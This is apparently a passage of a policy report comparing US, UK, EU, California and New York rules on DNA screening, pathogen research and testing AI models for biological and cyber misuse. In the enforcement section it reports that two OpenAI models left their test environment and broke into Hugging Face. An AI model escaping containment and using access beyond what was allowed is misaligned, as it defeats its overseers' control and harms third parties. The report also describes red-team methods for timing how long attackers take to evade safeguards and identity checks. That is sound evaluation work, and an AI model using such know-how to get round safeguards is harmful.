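The policy also leaves out many buyers and machines. Private laboratories without federal funding can still use a supplier that does no screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that the rules for machines cover only new ones, and that there are ways to modify DNA without ordering it. Suppliers also cannot see what a customer has bought elsewhere. Johns Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* had recommended an independent database that could compare orders across companies without revealing them to competitors. Kevin Esvelt of MIT still considered orders split among suppliers a problem after the new policy came out.

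Only Congress can extend screening to the whole American market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter asking it to do so, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in mid-November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The merged bill would cover every supplier and authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

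### From listed agents to expected outcomes

The rules on pathogen research have moved away from lists. *Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new property or strengthens one it already has. Scientists may do this to learn which changes would make a virus more dangerous or to prepare vaccines. Critics worry that an altered organism could escape the laboratory or that someone could use the findings to cause harm.

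Under a 2012 policy, a federally funded project needed special review only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Guidance from 2017 added research expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined the two approaches. One category still depended on a list of agents, which was now longer, and the other depended on whether an experiment could produce or enhance a pandemic pathogen.

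Research institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, is that replacement. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

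- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, or better able to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

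These outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, so the main change is the removal of the list of agents. "Biological agent" now means almost any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. This closes a gap, because a laboratory could have made an unlisted microbe dangerous without being covered by the old policy. The new policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which no list of known pathogens would include. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes National Institutes of Health (NIH) director Jay Bhattacharya, who argued that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

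Because the policy has no list of agents, assessors must rely on the phrase about societal consequences to separate dangerous projects from routine microbiology. The policy defines the phrase mainly through examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm product. It sets no threshold for the number of infections or the amount of money lost. A footnote adds that assessors should weigh the potential harm against any contribution to medical countermeasures such as vaccines.

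### Who decides

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must determine whether the project meets the definition and confirm the answer in writing. If the project might meet it, the scientist and an institutional review panel with at least five expert members analyse the risks and benefits. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency then checks the scientist's answer and can overrule it.

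The policy distinguishes dangerous research, which the government will not fund, from *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes. An agency can fund the latter only after a new national body, independent of the project, reviews it. This body has about 90 days to recommend whether to treat the work as permitted, and the agency makes the final decision.

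A single national body should produce more consistent answers than separate panels at hundreds of universities, but it reviews only projects somebody has already identified as potentially dangerous. To find others, each year it may audit up to 25% of the cases in which scientists said the definition did not apply. OSTP may also review a sample of studies to see whether agencies apply the policy consistently.

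The penalties encourage scientists to report doubtful cases. An institution or scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. If a project may have become dangerous research, the scientist must stop work immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

### Whether two assessors would agree

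Suppose a team wants to learn how easily a bacterium becomes resistant to a new antibiotic before doctors prescribe it. One assessor might classify the project as dangerous because resistance to treatment is among the seven outcomes and is quite likely to appear. Another might conclude that the policy does not apply because older drugs still kill the bacterium, so an escape could not cause significant harm to society.

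They would also have to judge probabilities without a defined threshold. The ban depends on a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but the policy doesn't define that phrase. It does say that a project "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This definition helps to identify projects that need a review, but the policy doesn't specify when a non-trivial risk becomes a substantial one, which determines whether the government can fund the work.

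Scientists have raised the same problem. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on reactions to it. Gronvall says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Agencies had paused about 40 projects in 2025, and roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. These cases suggest that officials who are unsure which research counts as dangerous will tend to stop work that is probably safe.

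More detailed guidance could reduce the disagreement. The policy directs funding agencies to issue it, but gives the deadline as 120 days in one place (November 2026) and 180 days in another (January 2027). A July notice from NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, keeps the paused projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

The policy covers a broad range of organisms, but its requirements, like those for DNA screening, apply only to recipients of federal funds. These institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research and report relevant privately funded projects once a year. Under the policy, a company that takes no federal money may still hurt its chances of funding later if it ignores equivalent safeguards.

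### Research done only on a computer

The funding ban in the July 2026 policy treats computer work differently from laboratory work. If a team uses software to design a biological agent and then proposes to make it, the usual definition applies to the proposal. Research that stays on the computer "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if the software designs new forms of biological agents.

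An *entity of concern* is a country, institution or person that the government lists because of security worries. The restriction covers research in a listed country, and research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The policy separately bans federal funding for any life sciences research in either category, so the exception for computer work adds no new test of danger. The government could fund a project in Boston but not one in a listed country that produces the same design.

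This makes the clause easy to apply. Once the lists are public, two assessors who know where the work takes place and who is involved should reach the same answer without predicting what a design would do. But they will not learn how dangerous the design is, because danger is not one of the clause's criteria. One practical argument for reviewing designs only when someone proposes to make them is that many computer designs will not work once made. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that only physical synthesis and evaluation can show whether an AI-generated design has any real use. However, a design can be copied and sent abroad before anyone reviews a proposal to make it.

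The policy leaves the monitoring of AI developments to a group of agencies that OSTP will convene. For now, the main federal check on a dangerous design is the November screening policy, which applies when someone tries to turn the design into DNA. Its duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of the AI models or design tools. Neither policy limits how much biological help a general-purpose model may give. Researchers have tried to measure that help in laboratory trials with novices.

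## American and British guidance on testing AI models for misuse

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was an attempt to describe when a general-purpose model's help becomes dangerous. It defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" and required companies developing them to report to the government, but it did not forbid any model or use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute then drafted guidelines for testing such models, and its British counterpart published principles for testing the models' safeguards.

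### The definition, phrase by phrase

To meet the order's definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, work in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order introduced its three examples, on weapons, cyber operations and escape from human control, with the words "such as by", so a model could also qualify in some other way.

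The example that covers biology is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make or use a weapon. Almost every phrase leaves the evaluator something to decide:

- "Substantially" has no number attached. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 10% complete it with the model. The model has doubled the success rate, but 90% of its users still fail.
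- "The barrier of entry" could be any of several obstacles. The U.S. AI Safety Institute later distinguished technical barriers, such as not knowing why an experiment failed, from operational ones, such as a lack of money or equipment, and motivational ones, such as the belief that the task is too hard. A model could lower the first and leave the second untouched.
- "Non-experts" covers a wide range of people. Gupta and colleagues did not count a course in anatomy or ecology towards their minimum for biology, but for nuclear weapons they set no minimum at all.
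- "Design, synthesize, acquire, or use" suggests that help with one stage is enough, although an attacker has to complete several.

The cyber example is a model "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. "Powerful" is as vague as "substantially", and "automated" could mean that the model works alone or that an operator checks each step. The evaluator also has to choose the targets. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that common flaws in websites are much easier to find than flaws in operating systems or firewalls. An evaluator might therefore conclude that a model meets the definition after testing it on 500 small websites, but not after testing the same model on ten operating systems.

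The two examples also require different kinds of test. The biology example refers to "lowering" a barrier, so an evaluator needs a baseline for comparison. The cyber example mentions neither a baseline nor non-experts, and could cover a model that is useful only to professionals. It does not cover a model that writes very persuasive deceptive emails but cannot find a software flaw. Such a model could qualify only if the words "such as by" are read as allowing cases beyond the listed examples.

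### Computation as a stand-in

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the order required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences. The order used computation because the government wanted reports while companies were still planning and training their models, before anyone could measure what the finished models could do. The biological threshold was lower because models of DNA and proteins tend to be much smaller than language models, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

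A developer can estimate this figure in advance. For language models, a common approximation is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would be just over the threshold:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶.

A model with 100 billion parameters and the same data would reach only a tenth of that. Under the interim test, its developer would not have had to report it, even if the model was good at designing weapons.

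*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why regulators choose such measures. Computation and model size are easy to define and measure, and they are among the few things that all uses of a general-purpose model have in common. But they are often poor proxies for harm, so the paper recommends regulating uses and impacts instead. This argument is most persuasive for harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring decisions. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a rule that applies only after someone misuses a model could come too late.

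The U.S. AI Safety Institute also describes the relationship between computation and misuse risk as uncertain. One reason, shown in its advice on cyber tests, is that a model can do better if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. The threshold did not count the computation this takes because it is used after training.

The order had required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance. The requirement to report test results would have given that guidance some force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, and developers could then ignore the guidance without breaking any federal reporting rule. Executive Order 14409 later introduced a threshold for cyber capability, but the threshold is classified.

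### The evidence in NIST AI 800-1

The guidance was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. The second draft kept the order's definition and, according to the notice copied on FR Tracker, added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

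The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidelines cover only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do. They set seven objectives and suggest records that could show whether a developer has met each one.

| Objective | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse | A list of threats, the reasons for choosing them and a risk assessment for each |
| Plan to manage it | Criteria that link abilities to safeguards, and steps to take if the safeguards prove inadequate |
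| Protect the model from theft | Security measures and the results of attempts to break in |
| Measure the risk | Test tasks, results and methods, and the red team's goal, skills, time and access |
| Reduce the risk before release | A list of safeguards, evidence that they work and the basis for the decision to release |
| Monitor and respond | Methods for detecting misuse, an incident process and a policy on reporting flaws |
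| Disclose practices | A public report and a description of how the developer reports incidents |

The evidence on measurement would be the most useful to a third-party evaluator, because the institute wants developers to describe each test of ability in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The institute also recommends that developers publicly promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test models in good faith. Without such a promise, a researcher who tries to defeat a safeguard may be breaking the company's terms of service. The institute also suggests giving vetted researchers versions with fewer safeguards.

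The draft's main weakness is its guidance on deciding whether to release a model. The institute asks the developer to show that the remaining risk is within "the organization's risk tolerances". An outsider with the complete file could check whether the company had kept to its own limit, but the draft gives no standard for judging whether that limit was too high.

### The appendix on chemical and biological misuse

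The biology tests in the draft range from cheap to expensive. A developer can put hundreds or thousands of questions to the model, ask it for practical guidance on a task, or have specialists question it. The developer can also run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. The U.S. AI Safety Institute regards uplift studies as generally better evidence than expert opinion of what people can do in practice. It advises developers to recruit enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and to look closely at the best performers as well as the average, since the danger could come from a few unusually successful people. It also advises them to err on the side of caution when test results conflict.

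Developers with little money can compare a new model with a better-known one. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives significant help with making viruses. If model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, its developer might conclude that the risk from B is manageable. This shortcut is practical, but the argument is weak because a lower score suggests only that B is less helpful than A, and B could still be helpful enough to matter. The institute warns that performance on one task may be unreliable evidence about performance on another, even when the two seem related.

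The appendix also contains the nearest thing in the draft to a list of prohibited uses. It sorts seven kinds of ability into three classes and suggests different access rules for each:

- Combining scientific knowledge, for example in a literature review, has many legitimate uses. Basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough.
- Laboratory assistance, laboratory automation, the acquisition or synthesis of agents, and their design have important legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm. Developers may also want to confirm that the user belongs to a suitable institution.
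- Weaponisation and the evasion of biosecurity controls have few or no legitimate uses. Developers may restrict access to them very tightly.

The table puts help with making a dangerous agent in the middle class because scientists who develop treatments may need it. A model could give this help to a verified virologist, or refuse everyone, and be consistent with the table. The institute calls the table an example, and developers can draw the lines elsewhere.

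One entry covers designs for the agents described in the 2024 policy on pathogen research, which the government has since replaced. An evaluator using the table now would have to choose between the old definition and the new one.

### The appendix on cyber misuse

The cyber appendix has no comparable table. It describes three ways in which a model could increase the harm from attacks. *Automation* lets the same attackers make more attempts, *attainment* makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and *accessibility* lets more people take part. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives a worked example of the first. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time, each attack needs only 80% as much of that time, so the number of attacks can rise by a quarter:

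1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

If that kind of attack had been causing $1 billion of damage a year, the model would add $250 million. The institute cautions that the real effect could be smaller, because attackers would move on to harder targets, or larger, because cheaper attacks would attract more attackers. Evaluators can use the method to turn a test result into an estimate of harm, but the draft does not specify how much extra harm would be too much.

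The appendix is more definite about what a test result can show. Puzzles from hacking contests are popular tests, but they are smaller and simpler than real systems. A model that fails puzzles experts solve quickly will probably also fail to find real flaws that take experts much longer to find. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned from published solutions or may be good only at puzzles. Contest results are therefore better evidence that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one.

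The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. A model that is right once in 50 tries could be valuable to an attacker who can test each answer on a private copy of the target, but it would be much less useful against a closely monitored system, where the first failure might raise an alarm. An evaluator has to know which situation the rule covers before choosing a pass mark.

### Public comments and the fate of the draft

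Some commenters thought following the first draft would require measurements that no one could yet make. The software trade association SIIA suggested using the label "aspirational" for practices that had no technical guidance. The second draft partly addressed this with a footnote acknowledging that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve in full.

Others wanted more realistic tests. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, recommended assessing models together with the tools they can use. The biology appendix supports this with pilot studies by the American and British institutes, in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they had programming and bioinformatics software. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, wanted red teams to include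 specialists and developers to explain how far their results apply to products that other companies build on the same model. This is a gap for evaluators because a safeguard that works in the developer's own chatbot may be missing from another company's product.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) proposed separating predictable risks from those that depend on context. Evaluators could write tests for predictable risks in advance, but would need to know more about the user to test for context-dependent ones. The cyber appendix acknowledges this difficulty but does not resolve it.

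The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST's second draft included many of the group's recommendations. NIST (2025) took comments on that draft until 15 March. According to a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), the guidelines were still an active draft in August 2025. By then CAISI had replaced the institute that wrote them.

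### The British principles

The British institute published its own guidance in February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* covers less ground than the American draft. It concerns only safeguards and leaves out protection against the theft of a model. It comes with a template of questions for developers to answer, and the AI Security Institute summarises the process in five steps:

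1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that maintain the other safeguards over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-team results.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

In the first step, the developer rewrites its policy as a requirement and, ideally, specifies the attackers and its assumptions. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at the institute, the requirement is the limit on expected harm, and the attacker is a novice working alone who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer assumes, among other things, that its test requests resemble a real attacker's, that its red team is more skilled than the average novice attacker, and that the model behaves the same in tests as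 in use.

An outsider can challenge any of these statements before seeing a result. Writing them down first also stops the developer from changing the target afterwards. If a red team got past the safeguards in 40 hours, a developer that had not specified which attackers the safeguards should stop could claim that it only meant to stop people who give up after ten hours.

The assumptions can change the result as much as the safeguards do. In the example, the developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and checks identities so that they cannot easily return. Bans would disrupt the main red-team exercise, so the developer does not enforce them there. It records when a ban would have happened and adds the time that a second team needs to get around the identity checks. If the first team took 30 hours and earned three bans, and a new account took five hours to obtain, the total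 would be:

30 + (3 × 5) = 45 hours.

If a new account took only ten minutes, the total would be 30.5 hours, even with the same model and classifiers. An evaluator checking the claim would therefore have to check the identity system too.

The developer then compares the total time evasion takes with the time the model's answers would save. If evasion takes longer than the answers save, a rational attacker would do better without the model. Clymer and colleagues say that their estimates of attackers' behaviour are highly uncertain, and that the method is hard to apply where a few requests could cause great harm, where harm follows too quickly for the developer to respond, or where there are many ways to cause it. The last problem is common in cybersecurity. For such cases they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If the red team cannot get the model to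 do those tasks, it probably cannot get the model to do the others.

The AI Security Institute considers it important for third parties to gather or review the evidence. It also sees value in sharing the developer's final justification with them and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary. This would let outsiders examine the developer's argument as well as the score.

### Who writes the list and the pass mark

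Neither institute wrote a binding list of prohibited uses or set a pass mark. The American draft has more material for such a list, while the British principles are clearer about what a testable requirement should look like.

| | Executive Order 14110 | NIST AI 800-1, second draft | British principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The model's abilities | Abilities and safeguards | Safeguards |
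| Who writes the list | The government, as three broad examples of dangerous ability | The developer, with examples from the government | The developer, from its own policies and commitments |
| Who sets the pass mark | The government, for computation only | The developer, as its risk tolerance | The developer, as its stated requirement |
| What follows if a model exceeds or fails it | A duty to report, until January 2025 | Nothing in law | Nothing in law |

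It makes sense to give developers this role because they know their models best, and a figure that a government fixed in 2025 might have been obsolete within a year. The government knows more about the attackers, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute envisages officials giving developers descriptions of them to use in tests. Officials could do this without publishing anything secret.

A developer that sets its own pass mark has a commercial reason to set it low, and different pass marks make companies' results hard to compare. Suppose one company requires its safeguards to stop novices for 10 hours and another requires 100. If the first company's safeguards last 20 hours and the second's last 80, the first passes and the second fails, although the second has the stronger safeguards. An evaluator could confirm both results, but a reader who saw only "pass" and "fail" would choose the model with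 the weaker safeguards.

Voluntary reporting has not closed this gap. Gupta and colleagues cite a review, STREAM, in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They also find that companies' safety frameworks define and evaluate their thresholds in substantially different ways.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the 12 safety frameworks that companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and notes that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements. A company could then be legally required to report on a standard it wrote itself.

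## The EU code of practice and the California and New York laws

The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable AI models to assess those models' gravest risks, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The rules in all three places name biological weapons and cyberattacks among these risks. None gives a test score at which a model counts as too dangerous, so each developer sets its own.

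### The duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from a society for technology lawyers, cites lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as an example of such a risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

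In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that details how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies can choose another way to comply. The code's safety and security chapter matters only to companies with duties under Article 55 of the Act, which covers models with systemic risk, according to the law firm AKD's guide, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

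The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text and a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to respond, for example by updating the threshold or letting companies contest the presumption quickly.

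### The entries on weapons and cyber offence

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people.

The code's weapons entry covers "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model can do this by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the harm they could achieve, at any stage from a weapon's design to its use. The biology example in Biden's order concerned only non-experts, while the code also covers a model that helps a trained scientist make a weapon deadlier. Because the entry includes accidents, it also applies to people who mean no harm.

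The cyber entry covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including those on critical infrastructure. Again, the risk includes a model lowering the barriers to such attacks or increasing their impact, even if it does not act alone. An evaluator would still have to decide whether a campaign of a million simple deceptive emails counts as sophisticated.

Neither entry defines "significantly" with a number or names a baseline for comparison. The code is much more exact about attackers who might steal a model's weights. Companies must plan for outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for attacks. The code has no such description of people who want a model's help with a weapon or an intrusion. Each company writes its own misuse scenarios and must match the skill of the attackers in them when it tests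 the model. An outside evaluator could therefore judge two companies' protection against theft by a common standard, but might find that their misuse tests assume quite different attackers.

### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define *risk tiers*, levels of danger based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and justify its claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider can check a measurable tier more easily than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" harm, the wording in OpenAI's framework.

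But the company decides what to measure. The *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers from the non-profit evaluator METR, includes an example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence that involves a model that can carry out attacks autonomously. The code does not prescribe this wording, and companies may change it. One company could adopt the example unchanged while another also counted attacks that a person directs, so the same model might reach the second company's unacceptable tier but not the first's.

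Companies must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests underestimated it or the safeguards fail. If a tier began at 50% of test tasks completed and the margin were ten percentage points, the company would treat a model that completed 40% as having reached the tier. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so another company could choose two points.

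A model that reaches a tier can still go on the market if the company shows that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Otherwise, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

### When the code requires an outside evaluator

Besides doing its own tests, a signatory must normally have independent external evaluators test the model before release. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

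A company can go without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is practical because few people have the necessary skills, but a company could also fail to find evaluators because it offered unattractive terms.

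The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. It makes sense not to spend scarce experts' time on a model weaker than one already on sale, but the company makes the comparison, and the reference can be a model that was on the market before the code existed and never went through the code's full assessment. A model cleared this way might also serve as a reference later, so small increases in ability could add up over several releases.

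After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had only recommended a promise not to sue, while the EU code, which companies use to show they are obeying the law, includes one.

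Most outsiders will still see much less than the regulator. A company sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. The public gets a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the powers the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

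The office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The code's chairs had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU found out from a company blog post. The code gives a signatory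 five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved, but in July the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties.

The AI Office has the power to evaluate models itself, so it need not rely on a company's results. But if its own tests gave a worse result, it would have no official tier to compare that result with, and it would have to argue that the company's tier or safety margin was inappropriate.

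### The definition California and New York share

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that she signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

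New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes its definition of *catastrophic risk* almost word for word from California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both laws apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to serious harm. In both laws, serious harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

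- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same clause covers acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed them.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The amended definition is broader on this point, because a risk can be foreseeable and material without being probable.

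The laws set specific casualty and damage figures, but no test can measure these harms before a model is released. An evaluator can measure how well the model helps with a task, and must then forecast what an attacker would do with that help. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million of damage would not meet the threshold, even though the total damage would be $2 billion.

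### Expert-level help and public information

Neither state defines "expert-level assistance". It could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help advanced enough to be useful to an expert. A patient explanation of basic laboratory technique might qualify on the first reading but not on the second. Gupta and colleagues tested a model that could teach biology well, but they did not confirm that it gave material uplift in biology. Its teaching might still count as expert-level assistance, and a regulator would then have to decide separately whether it would materially contribute to mass casualties.

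Both laws exclude risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in a "substantially similar" form, as long as that other source is not itself a foundation model. The requirement for another source partly settles the question about baselines, since improvements in free models alone will not raise the laws' baseline. A developer cannot argue that last year's free chatbot gave the same answer, although it could under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft.

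The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines information, for example by drawing on 30 published papers to write one clear plan. Every fact in the plan is public, but a beginner could not have found the plan itself anywhere. One evaluator might call the papers "substantially similar" to the plan because they have the same content, while another might say that the difference in form is what helps the beginner. A model can also correct a user's mistakes as they arise, and it's unclear whether an exclusion for "information" covers that help.

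The EU code has no equivalent exclusion. Whether information is already public still matters under the code, because a model that only repeats what is in a library book is unlikely to lower the barriers significantly.

### Cyberattacks with and without a human in charge

The two state laws cover a model that helps a person make a weapon, but their cyber clause does not cover a model that helps a person break into computer systems if that person meaningfully supervises it. A criminal gang that approved each of the model's steps could use it to find flaws in hospital systems and cause $2 billion of damage without triggering the clause.

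Whether the clause applies therefore depends on the word "meaningful," which neither law defines. In the largely automated intrusion that a developer reported in November 2025, the people involved did little of the work but might still have made the important decisions. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that was meaningful oversight. The laws also do not specify whose oversight matters, so a developer might argue that an attack falls outside the clause if the criminal supervised it.

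The limit may exist because a person who directs an attack is already guilty of a crime, whereas nobody may be clearly responsible for what an unsupervised model does. But the same reasoning would exclude help with biological weapons, which both laws cover. The limit also leaves out the kind of misuse an evaluator can most easily imagine today, in which a capable model helps a human attacker work faster.

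| | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact, for any malicious actor | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattack that a person directs | Covered if large-scale and sophisticated | Outside the cyber clause if the person's oversight is "meaningful" |
| Cyberattack without supervision | Covered if large-scale and sophisticated | Covered |
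| Information already public | No specific exclusion | Excluded if a source other than a foundation model has it in similar form |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Start date | Duties in the Act from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | California: 1 January 2026. New York: 1 January 2027 |

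### What the state laws require of developers

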